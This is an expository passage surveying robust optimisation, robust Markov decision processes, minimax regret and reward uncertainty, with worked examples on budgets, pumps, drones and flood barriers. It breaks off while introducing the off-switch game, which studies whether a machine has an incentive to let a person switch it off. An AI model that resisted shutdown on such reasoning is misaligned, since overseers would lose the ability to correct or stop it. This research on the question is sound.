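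The robust designs leaked 0.065 with an ellipsoid and 0.110 with a box, and the leakage hardly changed even with errors of 2%. The box design leaked more because it also guarded against all 40 errors taking their worst values at once. In return, it met the signal requirement in every trial, while the ellipsoid design missed it by up to 0.009 when errors reached 2%.

With no deviations from the design, the robust antenna leaked three to six times as much as the ordinary one. The same paper describes a frame of elastic bars for which robustness barely reduced performance. A stray load one hundredth the size of the main load deformed the ordinary frame 17 times as much as the main load did. The robust frame fixed this and was only 0.2% less rigid under the main load. The performance lost to robustness therefore has to be computed for each problem.

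### A budget for 100 parts

In an invented example, a firm has to buy 100 parts that it expects to cost 10 each, but each price could be up to 5 higher or lower. With a box set, the firm must set aside 100 × 15 = 1,500. With a budget of 30 full overruns, it needs 1,000 + 30 × 5 = 1,150, which would also cover 60 overruns of 2.5. There are about 3 × 10²⁵ ways to choose which 30 parts overrun. Duality replaces the search over these combinations with a single problem, minimising 30*z* + Σ *p*ⱼ, where *z* and every *p*ⱼ are non-negative and *z* + *p*ⱼ ≥ 5 for each part. The minimum is at *z* = 5 and every *p*ⱼ = 0, which gives the 150 added to the expected cost of 1,000.

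The guarantee so far involves no probabilities. If the deviations are independent and symmetric (a price is as likely to be too high by a given amount as too low by that amount), the chance that the reserve falls short is at most exp(−Γ²/(2*n*)), where *n* is the number of parts and Γ is the budget. For 100 parts and a budget of 30 overruns, this is exp(−30²/200), or about 1.1%.

| Full overruns covered | Money set aside | Upper limit on the chance of exceeding it |
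|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,050 | 61% |
| 20 | 1,100 | 14% |
| 30 | 1,150 | 1.1% |
| 40 | 1,200 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 1,500 | 0 |

Protecting against 100 overruns instead of 30 adds 350 to the cost and removes a risk of at most 1.1%. That 1.1% bound is quite loose. If each price is equally likely to be 5 or 15, the total exceeds 1,150 less than 0.1% of the time. An ellipsoid with Ω = 3 gives the same reserve as the budget of 30, since 3 × √(100 × 25) = 150.

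The proof shows where the two assumptions enter. Let ζⱼ be the deviation of part *j* divided by 5, so that it lies between −1 and 1. For any positive number *t*, Markov's inequality gives:

P(Σ ζⱼ ≥ Γ) ≤ exp(−*t*Γ) × E[exp(*t* Σ ζⱼ)]

The deviations are independent, so the expected value on the right is the product of *n* terms, E[exp(*t*ζⱼ)]. They are also symmetric, so each term is at most (eᵗ + e⁻ᵗ)/2, which is at most exp(*t*²/2). The right-hand side is therefore at most exp(*nt*²/2 − *t*Γ). Setting *t* = Γ/*n* minimises this bound, giving exp(−Γ²/(2*n*)).

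### When overruns share a cause

Now suppose all the parts contain steel. There is a 10% chance that steel becomes more expensive and adds 2 to every price, a 10% chance that it becomes cheaper and takes 2 off every price, and otherwise prices don't change. The deviations are still symmetric and are smaller than before, but they are no longer independent. If steel becomes more expensive, the total is 1,200, so the chance of exceeding 1,150 is 10%, nine times the supposed limit.

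Lopsided errors do even more damage. If each price independently has a 70% chance of being 5 above the estimate of 10 and a 30% chance of being 5 below it, the total exceeds 1,150 more than 80% of the time. Errors like these could occur if an optimistic supplier provided the estimate.

In both cases the original guarantee still holds, because 1,150 is enough whenever the net overrun is no more than 150, but the figure of 1.1% is wrong. The firm can correct this by including the shared cause in the uncertainty set. Suppose steel can move every price by up to 3 and separate causes can move each one by up to 2. Full protection against steel costs 300, and protection against the separate causes with Γ = 30 costs 60, so the firm sets aside 1,360. The limit of 1.1% then applies again, provided the separate causes are independent and symmetric. Under deep uncertainty, however, the parties may disagree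 about which causes are shared, and they can't resolve that disagreement by choosing a different Γ.

Ben-Tal and colleagues doubt that a probabilistic guarantee is always useful. Like Knight on one-off decisions, they point out that someone who relies on a pension fund does so only once. This objection seems too strong, since a saver still has good reason to prefer a 1% chance of ruin to a 10% chance. Their practical point about safety margins is more convincing. Engineers often make the bars of a bridge 30% to 50% thicker than the calculations require, and a planner can add a similar margin by enlarging the uncertainty set. With a single probability distribution, however, giving more weight to one danger means giving less to others, because the probabilities must add up to one.

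### Sets of probability distributions

Planners often have some data, but not enough to determine a distribution. Distributionally robust optimisation is for this situation. Its uncertainty set 𝒫 contains probability distributions, and the planner solves:

minimise over *x* the maximum over *P* in 𝒫 of E_P[ℓ(*x*, *Z*)]

Here *Z* is the uncertain data and ℓ is the loss from decision *x*. This is Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility with losses in place of utilities. It becomes robust optimisation if the set contains every distribution over the possible values of *Z*.

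In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a review of the theory, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) credit the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Very different distributions can have the same mean and variance, so sets defined by these two values, like Scarf's, include some that the data would rule out. Newer methods start from the distribution of the data and include every distribution within a certain distance of it.

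A common measure of the distance between distributions is the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is pictured as piles of earth, the distance is the least work needed to reshape one into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it travels. The set then contains infinitely many distributions, but with *N* data points, a worst one, if it exists, needs at most *N* + 1 points. For many types of loss, duality again turns the problem into a finite one. As data accumulate, the planner can shrink the radius of the set, and the solution approaches the best one under the true distribution.

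The method also has a close link to regularisation, a standard technique in machine learning. A model fitted to limited data tends to pick up accidents of the sample, so engineers add a penalty for large coefficients. Take a model that predicts the water level in a city from the river's flow with a straight line of slope *w*, and judge it by its average absolute error. If the flow readings may shift by *r* on average, the predictions shift by at most *r* × |*w*| on average. With no limit on how far any single reading may move, the worst case is:

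average error on the data + *r* × |*w*|

An engineer who adds a penalty of strength *r* minimises exactly this quantity. If *r* is 500 cubic metres per second, a slope of 4 cm per 1,000 cubic metres per second adds 2 cm to the worst-case error, and a slope of 10 cm adds 5 cm. Kuhn and colleagues think that such results help to explain why regularisation works so well in practice. An engineer who tunes the penalty is therefore also choosing an uncertainty set, perhaps without realising it. A related technique is adversarial training, in which engineers train a model on inputs altered to mislead it. Designers can treat the errors of a reward model in a similar way.

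Robust optimisation is also connected to the Bayesian view. Kuhn and colleagues describe the problem as a game in which the planner picks a decision and nature responds with the worst distribution in the set. If the game has an equilibrium, the robust decision is also the best response to one distribution in the set, which statisticians call the least favourable. A Bayesian who believed in that distribution could make the same choice. But the least favourable distribution depends on the loss, so a planner who changed the objective might also have to change beliefs about the world. A Bayesian would not accept this, because those beliefs should not depend on the objective.

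According to Kuhn and colleagues, even rhesus macaques share the dislike of unknown odds that Ellsberg described in people. This may explain why worst-case methods appeal to people, but it doesn't show that these methods lead to better decisions. A more serious limitation is that an uncertainty set built around past data protects only against futures that resemble the past. Storm records can justify a radius for next winter's surges, but the radius for the sea level in 2100 has to be a matter of judgement.

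### Info-gap theory

Robust optimisation fixes the uncertainty set and looks for the best guaranteed result. Info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, fixes an acceptable result and looks for the decision that can tolerate the largest error. In the parts example, a firm with 1,150 to spend can tolerate 30 full overruns, and one with 1,300 can tolerate 60. In general, the robustness of a decision *x* is:

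ĥ(*x*) = the largest *h* such that *R*(*x*, *u*) ≥ *r* for every *u* in *U*(*h*)

Here *R* is the result, *r* is the lowest acceptable result, and *U*(*h*) contains all values of the uncertain quantity *u* within a distance *h* of the best estimate. The method picks the decision with the highest ĥ. Users do not have to say how wrong the estimate might be, which is attractive when nobody knows.

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has long objected that info-gap theory is unsuited to severe uncertainty. In *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013), Sniedovich argues that it measures only the size of the safe region around a given estimate. Suppose a town's best estimate is that the sea will rise by 60 cm, but anything from 0 to 200 cm is possible. A dyke is acceptable for a rise of 30 to 90 cm, since a smaller rise would make it a waste of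 money and a larger one would overtop it. A more expensive barrier is acceptable for a rise of 40 to 200 cm. The dyke's robustness, meaning the largest error in either direction that it can tolerate, is 30 cm, and the barrier's is 20 cm. Info-gap theory therefore recommends the dyke, although the barrier is acceptable over a range more than twice as wide.

The philosopher Jan Sprenger, whom Sniedovich quotes in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), shares this concern. He asks what justifies basing the analysis on a single estimate from a model that may be highly biased, and adds that the measure of distance from the estimate is also likely to affect the outcome. With several uncertain quantities, for instance, the ranking of decisions can depend on whether the analyst measures errors in percentages or in physical units.

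Sniedovich also argues that info-gap theory is just maximin under a new name. *Wald's Mighty Maximin* shows that a maximin problem can be written as maximising a payoff subject to constraints that must hold in every state. Info-gap theory fits this form if the planner chooses *x* and *h* together and the payoff is *h*.

Ben-Haim replies that the method is not a worst-case analysis, because there is no worst case to find if the possible error has no known limit. The planner aims for a good enough result instead of the best guaranteed one. According to Sniedovich's account in *When the Info-Gap Spin Goes Marching in!*, Ben-Haim also argues that the two strategies involve different behaviour even when they look alike to an observer. Although the two are mathematically equivalent, a planner who can name an acceptable result but not a worst case may find Ben-Haim's version easier to use.

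The objection about the estimate matters more for deep uncertainty. Defenders of info-gap theory say that a planner has to start from the best available estimate, and that it is useful to know how wrong that estimate can be before a plan fails. Ben-Haim (2012) adds that robust decisions made without probabilities are sometimes also likely to succeed. That requires values closer to the estimate to tend to be more likely, which is in doubt when the estimate is poor.

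The same objection applies to robust optimisation if its uncertainty set is a small region around a guess. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski could justify their narrow ranges because the NETLIB coefficients were probably accurate to three or four digits. A planner without such a justification can at least repeat the calculation with other estimates. In the town's case, the recommendation switches from the dyke to the barrier when the estimate exceeds 65 cm. If experts' estimates fall on both sides of that figure, the town can't use the robustness scores to choose between the dyke and the barrier.

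## What theory shows about robust policies over time

Robust optimisation, as described so far, covers a single decision, but the operators of a storm barrier decide again at each storm. Robust Markov decision processes (robust MDPs) apply maximin to such sequences of decisions. The designer knows the states, actions and rewards, but not the transition probabilities, except that they lie in an uncertainty set, for instance all values close to the frequencies in past records. The designer evaluates each policy under the probabilities in the set that are worst for it, and looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces the idea to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave.

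### The robust Bellman equation

In an ordinary MDP, the value *v*(*s*) of a state is the expected discounted reward from that state onwards under the best policy. The Bellman equation links it to the values of the states that can come next:

*v*(*s*) = max over *a* of [R(*s*, *a*) + γ Σₛ′ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *v*(*s′*)]

The robust Bellman equation adds a minimum over the possible transition probabilities:

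*v*(*s*) = max over *a* of min over P in 𝒫(*s*, *a*) of [R(*s*, *a*) + γ Σₛ′ P(*s′*) *v*(*s′*)]

Here 𝒫(*s*, *a*) is the set of possible transition probabilities after action *a* in state *s*. The equation assumes that nature can pick the worst member of each set separately. This property is called (*s*, *a*)-rectangularity because any horizontal position in a rectangle can go with any vertical one.

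Under the weaker assumption of *s*-rectangularity, nature still picks separately for each state, but the probabilities for different actions in the same state can depend on each other. The best policy may then have to choose its actions at random. With π(*a* | *s*) for the probability of choosing action *a*, the equation becomes:

*v*(*s*) = max over π of min over P in 𝒫(*s*) of Σₐ π(*a* | *s*) [R(*s*, *a*) + γ Σₛ′ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *v*(*s′*)]

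### Robust value iteration

The equation has *v* on both sides, so a solver starts with a guess and improves it. For an (*s*, *a*)-rectangular set, the steps are:

1. Give every state a starting value, such as 0.
2. For each state and action, find the probabilities in the set that make the reward plus the discounted value of the next state as low as possible.
3. Give each state the highest of these worst-case results as its new value.
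4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no value changes by more than ε(1 − γ). Every value is then within ε of the solution.
5. In each state, choose the action with the highest worst-case result.

Suppose a town drains its streets with a pump. Running it hard earns 10 units a day, with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3 that the pump then breaks down for good. Running it gently earns 7, with a breakdown probability between 0.05 and 0.1. A broken pump earns nothing, so the worst case is always the higher probability. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, if a working pump's current value is *v*, running it hard today is worth 10 + 0.9 × 0.7 × *v* and running it gently is worth 7 + 0.9 × 0.9 × *v*.

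| Round | Run hard | Run gently | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 7.00 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 16.30 | 15.10 | 16.30 |
| 3 | 20.27 | 20.20 | 20.27 |
| 4 | 22.77 | 23.42 | 23.42 |
| Limit | 33.21 | 36.84 | 36.84 |

Running the pump hard is the better choice in the first three rounds because they cover only a few days. From the fourth round on, the risk of losing the pump outweighs the extra income. Each round reduces the largest remaining error by at least 10%, since γ is 0.9. A town that trusted the lowest breakdown probabilities would run the pump hard, for a value of 52.6 instead of 48.3.

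### Two actions with one unknown probability

An example from Grand-Clément shows how much the two kinds of rectangularity can differ. From the starting state, action 1 leads to a good state with probability *p* and to a bad one otherwise. Action 2 leads to the good state with probability 1 − *p*. The good state gives a reward of 1 and the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start. If *p* is either 0 or 1, this could describe two unlabelled levers, one of which works.

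If a policy chooses action 1 with probability *x*, it reaches the good state with probability *xp* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *p*). That equals 1 − *x* when *p* is 0 and *x* when *p* is 1, so the policy can guarantee only the smaller of the two. The guaranteed probability is 0 if the policy always chooses the same action and 1/2 if it chooses each action equally often. Rewards arrive every second step, so the guaranteed total with equal mixing is ½ × γ/(1 − γ²). With γ = 0.9, this is 2.37, half of the 4.74 that someone who knew *p* could earn when *p* is 0 or 1.

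If nature can now pick *p* separately for each action, it can set *p* to 0 for action 1 and to 1 for action 2. Both actions then always lead to the bad state, so no policy can guarantee more than 0.

The designer therefore has to know why *p* is uncertain. If the only question is which lever is which, the (*s*, *a*)-rectangular model includes an impossible case in which both levers fail. Mixing also works only if the value of *p* cannot depend on which action the policy has drawn. Against an attacker who can see the action and respond, the guarantee is again 0.

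Mixing also has a practical drawback. Grand-Clément points out that it would be hard to explain to hospital practitioners why a random number generator picks the treatment. With (*s*, *a*)-rectangular sets there is always a best policy that does not randomise, which may be one reason to prefer these sets even where they are a little too pessimistic.

### Why rectangular problems are easier to solve

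Once the policy is fixed, finding the worst-case transition probabilities is itself an MDP, in which the actions are the transition probabilities and the goal is to minimise the reward. In an ordinary MDP, the action chosen in one state does not restrict the choice in any other, so a solver can work through the states one at a time. Under rectangularity, the transition probabilities chosen in one state likewise do not restrict the choice in any other.

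If one unknown affects several states, the value that does most harm in one state may help the policy in another, so the worst case depends on all the states together. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors that even computing the worst case of a single fixed policy can be NP-hard. An example is a traveller who moves at random along one-way roads between *n* towns and earns 1 on each visit to the home town. Nature sets the probability of taking each road. The probabilities of the roads out of each town must add up to 1, and so must those of the roads into it.

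The worst case keeps the traveller away from home for as long as possible. Under these constraints, the traveller returns within *n* steps on average, so the total reward is at least 1/(1 − γⁿ). The worst case equals this bound only if some round trip visits every town once. Deciding whether a map allows such a trip is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard. Without the constraint on incoming roads, the problem would be rectangular, and a solver could find the worst case quickly.

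This difficulty is hard to avoid with any general method based on the robust Bellman equation. Grand-Clément proves that, for a closed, bounded and convex uncertainty set, the equation gives the right answer for every choice of rewards, starting point and discount factor only if the set is *s*-rectangular. A designer who wants to keep the links between states therefore has to use another method or limit the problems the method must solve.

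### When rectangular policies are too cautious

Suppose a drone has to deliver a parcel and return. It completes a leg with probability 0.6 against the wind and always completes one with the wind behind it. A van would complete the trip with probability 0.5. The wind blows steadily from the east or the west, but nobody knows which. Either way, the drone faces the wind on only one leg, so it completes the trip with probability 0.6 and is better than the van.

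A rectangular set allows the wind to vary independently on each leg. The worst case is then a headwind in both directions, with a success probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the robust policy sends the van, even though the van is the worse option in every situation that can really occur. On a journey with more legs, the worst-case success probability would be even lower.

The same caution helps if the wind can change during the flight. Grand-Clément shows that, for convex *s*-rectangular sets, a policy that is optimal against the worst fixed transition probabilities in the set keeps its guarantee when those probabilities can change at every step. Rectangular sets therefore suit conditions that vary from step to step better than they suit a single unknown fact.

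### Coupled uncertainty sets

One remedy is to build the links between states into the uncertainty set. Grand-Clément covers three families of such sets that remain tractable under additional assumptions. One, "lightning does not strike twice", limits the number of states whose probabilities can differ from the estimates. This limit resembles the budget of price overruns in robust optimisation.

For example, suppose a drone must cross ten zones. The estimated chance of losing it is 1% in each zone, but the true chance could be as high as 5%. If all ten zones can be at their worst, the drone's chance of getting through could be as low as 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If at most two zones can be at their worst, it could be as low as 0.99⁸ × 0.95², or about 83%. A designer who plans for the worst case would choose a van that succeeds 70% of the time over the drone in the first case, but would choose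 the drone in the second.

The limit of two is hard to justify if the dangers share a cause, such as a storm that affects all ten zones. An *r*-rectangular set may then fit better. It describes the transitions in many states through a few shared factors, such as the weather, and the worst case is the one in which each factor takes its worst value.

### Minimax regret with a few prepared policies

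Listing complete models also keeps the links. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) uses a finite list of MDPs with the same states and actions. The regret of policy π in model *M* is V*(*M*) − V*(*M*, π), where V*(*M*) is the value of the best policy for that model. In the delivery problem, the list would contain one model with an east wind and one with a west wind. Sending the drone has no regret in either, and the calculation excludes the double headwind because neither model contains it.

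Lutz and colleagues assume that someone identifies the true model shortly before the policy has to run. A rescue team, for instance, may learn which roads a disaster has blocked only when it arrives, and it cannot train for every possible layout. It can prepare *k* policies in advance and use the best of them on the day. The problem is to choose π₁ to π*ₖ* so as to minimise:

max over *M* of min over *i* of [V*(*M*) − V(*M*, π*ᵢ*)]

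With the two unlabelled levers, a team that can prepare only one fixed action risks a regret of 4.74. A team that prepares both actions has no regret, provided someone finds out which lever works before the team starts.

Finding the best set of policies is NP-hard even when the set contains only one policy (*k* = 1). The proof turns a logical formula into a list of models, one for each condition in the formula. The policy's actions set the variables to true or false. A policy has zero regret only if it meets every condition, so finding one would solve a problem known to be NP-hard.

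Lutz and colleagues propose KAPS, an algorithm that searches through ways of dividing the models into *k* groups and looks for the best policy for each group. It discards partial solutions once it can show that they won't beat the best solution found so far. They first tested it with a single policy on 13 problems, with five minutes for each. KAPS achieved the lowest regret on 11 problems and proved its answer optimal on nine, while the only other exact method proved optimality on three. In a taxi problem with unreliable passengers, KAPS reduced regret to 12.5, compared with 21.3 for the best of the other methods.

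Adding a second policy helped more than any later addition. It reduced regret from 5.92 to zero in a power management problem, and from 1 to zero in a problem where an agent crosses a frozen lake without knowing where the holes are. These results are encouraging for teams that can use only a few procedures, but each test problem had at most 20 candidate models. The method also depends on identifying the right model in time. A rescue team can do this with a road survey, but a town has no way to find out today how high the sea will be in 2100. Minimax regret also remains menu-dependent here.

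### Best-effort policies

Several policies can tie under maximin even if one of them is better in every case except the worst. In *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) propose breaking such ties by looking for a policy that has the best worst-case guarantee and that no other policy dominates across the models in the set.

In one example, action 1 reaches a rewarding state with probability ξ and action 2 with probability 2ξ, where ξ is between 0 and 0.5. At ξ = 0 neither action ever reaches that state, so every policy has a worst-case value of 0 and is optimal by the maximin rule. Action 2 is better for every other value of ξ, so always choosing action 2 is the only best-effort policy.

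The algorithm first finds all policies with the best worst-case value. Among these, it keeps those that do best under the most favourable model in the set. If some still tie, it compares how quickly their values rise as the probabilities move away from the worst case and, if necessary, how quickly they fall as the probabilities move away from the best case. Abate and colleagues prove that a best-effort policy with an optimal guarantee always exists for *s*-rectangular sets.

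They also tested PRISM, a popular program for analysing MDPs, on a grid where an agent sometimes slips. For each direction, the agent could choose between an action with a fixed chance of slipping and one whose chance was never higher and could be lower. PRISM tended to return whichever action came first in the input file. It chose the better action in 85% to 90% of states when that action came first, and in 21% to 23% when it came second. With the new tie-break, it always chose the better action. On a grid of 10,000 states, the change increased the running time from 50 seconds to about 55.

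The improvement doesn't lower the worst-case guarantee, so there is little reason not to use it, but it applies only when policies tie on that guarantee. In the delivery problem with a rectangular set, the van guarantees 0.5 and the drone 0.36, so the best-effort policy still sends the van. Abate and colleagues suggest also considering policies whose guarantee is slightly below the best, which would require deciding how much of the guarantee to give up for better results in ordinary conditions.

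### Learning the model while acting

A policy that remembers what happened can sometimes do much better than one that doesn't. With the two levers, it can pull one at random, then keep pulling it forever if it works or switch to the other if it doesn't. This policy risks only the first reward, and Grand-Clément calculates its guaranteed total as γ(½ + γ²/(1 − γ²)). For γ = 0.9 that is 4.29, compared with 2.37 for mixing the levers equally forever.

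This result depends on *p* being exactly 0 or 1. If *p* can take any value in between, the worst case is *p* = 1/2, where both actions are equally good and there is nothing to learn, so the guarantee drops back to 2.37. Yet after the first try, the learning policy succeeds with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 0.82 when *p* is 0.9 and never less than 1/2. It therefore dominates equal mixing, although both have the same guarantee. The method of Abate and colleagues would miss the learning policy because it compares only policies that depend on the current state. Lutz and colleagues deliberately exclude policies with memory because a single one could contain many different procedures, making the limit of *k* meaningless.

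Learning can also backfire. If *p* can change at every visit, then in the worst case the lever the learning policy has settled on always fails. The policy then guarantees only its first chance at a reward, worth 0.45, while equal mixing still guarantees 2.37. Learning also helps less when mistakes are irreversible. The operators of a flood defence, for example, can't safely find out which gate is weak by waiting for one to fail. If the bad state were permanent, the guarantee from learning would fall from 4.29 to 2.37, even with *p* fixed at 0 or 1.

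### Models outside the set

All these guarantees hold only for models in the uncertainty set. In the pump example, running the pump gently guarantees the town a value of at least 36.84 if the chance of a breakdown is at most 0.1 a day. If the true chance is 0.2, the value is only 7/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 25, which is less than the 27 that running the pump hard would have been worth even in its own worst case.

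With enough data, a designer can attach a probability to the guarantee. Grand-Clément notes that if a set built from random observations has a 95% probability of containing the true model, the policy achieves its guaranteed value with a probability of at least 95%. The 95% must apply to the whole model at once. A designer might use separate data to estimate a range for each of 100 unknown probabilities, with each range having a 95% chance of containing the true value. The chance that all 100 ranges contain their true values is then 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. To reach 95% overall, each range would need about a 99.95% chance of containing its true value. The ranges would have to be wider, which would make the policy more cautious.

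Like other sets built from past data, such a set protects only against futures that resemble the past. Widening the ranges doesn't help if the model leaves out a state. If the town's model contains only a working pump and a broken one, no choice of probabilities will prepare the town for a power cut that stops an undamaged pump.

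## What theory shows when the objective is uncertain or contested

The robust methods described so far take the objective as given. A designer who does not know the objective can treat it like any other uncertainty and replace the single reward function with a set of them. When people disagree about the objective, no function in the set is the right one, so the designer needs a way to combine them.

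### Optimising for the worst reward function

Suppose a town is comparing two policies for its barrier. A flood costs 1,000 units, and a closure costs somewhere between 5 and 30. The figures are invented.

| Policy | Closures a year | Floods a year | Value if a closure costs 5 | Value if a closure costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close early | 3 | 0.01 | −25 | −100 |
| Close late | 1 | 0.05 | −55 | −80 |

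If the town must pick one of the two, maximin picks late closing, whose worst value is −80. Minimax regret picks early closing, whose largest regret is 20, compared with 30 for late closing.

These sums are simple because the policy alone determines how many closures and floods to expect, and the reward function only sets their prices. In general, the value of a policy π under a reward function *r* is:

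V(π, *r*) = Σ μ(*s*, *a*) × *r*(*s*, *a*)

Here μ(*s*, *a*) is the expected number of times, discounted, that the policy takes action *a* in state *s*. The value is therefore linear in the reward. If the set contains *K* reward functions, Grand-Clément shows that the maximin problem is a linear program:

maximise *t* subject to *t* ≤ Σ μ(*s*, *a*) × *rᵢ*(*s*, *a*) for every *i* from 1 to *K*

The solver also chooses μ from the visit counts that some policy can produce. The set of rewards does not have to be rectangular. Uncertain transition probabilities are harder to handle because they change the visit counts. If both the rewards and the transition probabilities are uncertain, and the reward depends on the next state, even finding the worst case of a single policy can be NP-hard.

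A machine may never observe its rewards, in which case it can't learn from them as it could in the example with two levers. In a similar example by Grand-Clément, one of two actions always gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing, but the machine doesn't start out with information about which is which. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, observing the rewards raises the guaranteed discounted total from 5 to 9.5.

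Different reward functions can also rank all policies identically. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) discusses a well-known case, in which each state *s* has an arbitrary number Φ(*s*) and the reward for moving from *s* to *s′* increases by γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*). Along any path the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, so every policy's value shifts by the same amount. Uncertainty sets usually contain many such duplicates, and an algorithm searching for the worst reward function can waste time moving between them. Liu and colleagues keep one reward function from each group of duplicates and set Φ to zero at the start, so that the values do not shift.

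Without that precaution, a shift can change what maximin recommends, just as the insurance payment did. Subtracting 80 from both values in the column for cheap closures makes maximin switch to early closing but doesn't change what minimax regret recommends. The zero point of a reward function is usually arbitrary, so this is a good reason to prefer minimax regret when the uncertainty is about the reward.

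### Asking users only what matters

The town could also try to find out what a closure costs. Suppose it asks the port whether the cost is at least 17.5, halfway between 5 and 30. If the answer is no, the cost is somewhere between 5 and 17.5. Early closing is better whenever a closure costs less than 20, so it has zero regret and the town can stop asking. If the answer is yes, late closing has a regret of at most 5, and the town can decide whether another question is worth asking.

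Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, turned this idea into a general method. The user starts with an upper and a lower bound for the reward of each action in each state. The program then finds the policy with the smallest largest regret:

1. Start with a short list of rivals, each consisting of a reward function and the best policy for it.
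2. Find the policy whose largest regret against the rivals on the list is smallest.
3. Search the whole set for the reward function that gives this policy the largest regret.
4. If that regret is larger than the one from step 2, add the new rival to the list and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

Next, the program picks a reward to ask about. For each reward, it multiplies the gap between the bounds by how often the current policy or its strongest competing policy would collect that reward, then picks the reward with the largest product. It asks the user whether that reward is at least the midpoint of its range, and either answer halves the gap.

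Regan and Boutilier tested the method on 20 random MDPs with 50 unknown rewards each, using simulated users. On average, it needed fewer than 100 questions to find a policy with no regret, and fewer than 50 to find one close to the best. At the end, 68% of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained. A simpler strategy that always halves the widest range of possible reward values left 16%, but reduced regret more slowly. In a problem of allocating computer resources with 900 combinations of state and action, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the combinations. Questions guided by maximin covered 68% of them and led to worse policies.

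Simulated users always answer correctly, but real users may confuse the immediate reward of a state with the value of what it leads to. Regan and Boutilier acknowledge this difficulty but do not address it. The exact calculation is also practical only for small MDPs, though an approximation gave errors well under 10% on average.

### Inferring the objective from behaviour

A designer can watch what people do instead of asking them what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would make a person's behaviour in an MDP optimal. Suppose the barrier's operators close the gates when the chance of a flood is 2% and leave them open when it is 0.2%. If the gates fail once in a hundred closures, closing is worthwhile when 0.99 × (chance of flood) × (cost of flood) exceeds the cost of a closure. The operators therefore behave as if a flood were between 51 and 505 times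 as bad as a closure. At a 1% chance of flood, the break-even ratio is 101, which falls inside that range, so their behaviour does not determine whether they would want the gates closed.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons why behaviour does not identify a unique reward function. A reward that is the same everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits any observation. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number does not change which behaviour is optimal. Two substantially different reward functions can also have the same optimal policy in the environment where the behaviour was observed.

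More observations of the same kind may not help. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that several reward functions typically fit even an infinite amount of data. Observing people in different situations can help more. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers a person who performs many tasks, each of which adds a known reward to the person's unknown one. Two candidates for the unknown reward lead to the same best policies in every possible task only if they differ by a constant, which has no practical importance. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) finds that, in one class of models, the policies of two agents with the same reward can identify it up to a constant only if the agents differ in a certain way.

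All these results assume that the observer knows how behaviour relates to the reward. If operators closed the gates at 2% out of habit or fear of blame, the observer would infer the wrong ratio.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Designers usually write a reward function by hand and test it in a few situations. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a machine should treat this function as evidence about what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, because there is none where she tests the robot. If the robot takes her reward function literally, it will drive through any lava it later encounters.

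The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a proxy objective the better the resulting behaviour is, by the designer's true standards, in the training environment. If *w* is the true reward function, *w̃* the written one and β the designer's assumed skill, then:

P(*w̃* | *w*) = exp(β × *U*(*w*, *w̃*)) / *Z*(*w*)

Here *U*(*w*, *w̃*) is the true value, under *w*, of what a robot trained on *w̃* does in the training environment. *Z*(*w*) is the sum of the numerator over all the reward functions the designer could have written. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each *w*.

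For a small invented example, suppose Alice could have written "avoid grass", which sends the robot along dirt, or "ignore grass", which sends it across grass. She wrote the first. The robot considers three equally likely possibilities for what she wants:

| True preference | Value of dirt path | Value of grass path | Chance of writing "avoid grass" (β = 1) | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
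| Avoids grass, indifferent to lava | 2 | 0 | 88% | 47% |
| Avoids grass and lava | 2 | 0 | 88% | 47% |
| Prefers grass, indifferent to lava | 0 | 2 | 12% | 6% |

The written function is strong evidence about grass, but it does not distinguish between the first two rows because the training environment contained no lava. A shortcut through lava would gain 5 units but lose 100 if Alice minds lava. The probability that she does is 0.47, so the shortcut has an expected value of 5 − 0.47 × 100 = −42, and the robot goes around.

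The inference would leave the robot equally uncertain about a harmless new surface such as gravel, so a robot that plans for the worst case would avoid gravel too. The inference is also hard to compute, because *Z*(*w*) requires working out what the robot would do under every reward function the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore approximate it, for example by treating the behaviour that the written function produces as if the designer had demonstrated it.

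*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to designers who write a separate reward function for each training environment. It assumes that, given the true reward, each function is independent of the others. But a designer who overlooks lava in one environment will probably overlook it in the next, so the robot may treat repeated mistakes as independent confirmation.

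### The off-switch argument

A machine can also leave the final decision to a person. Assistance games, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), model a machine that tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing what that reward is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses such a game to analyse when a machine has an incentive to let a person switch it off.

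Suppose an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The machine has three options:

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
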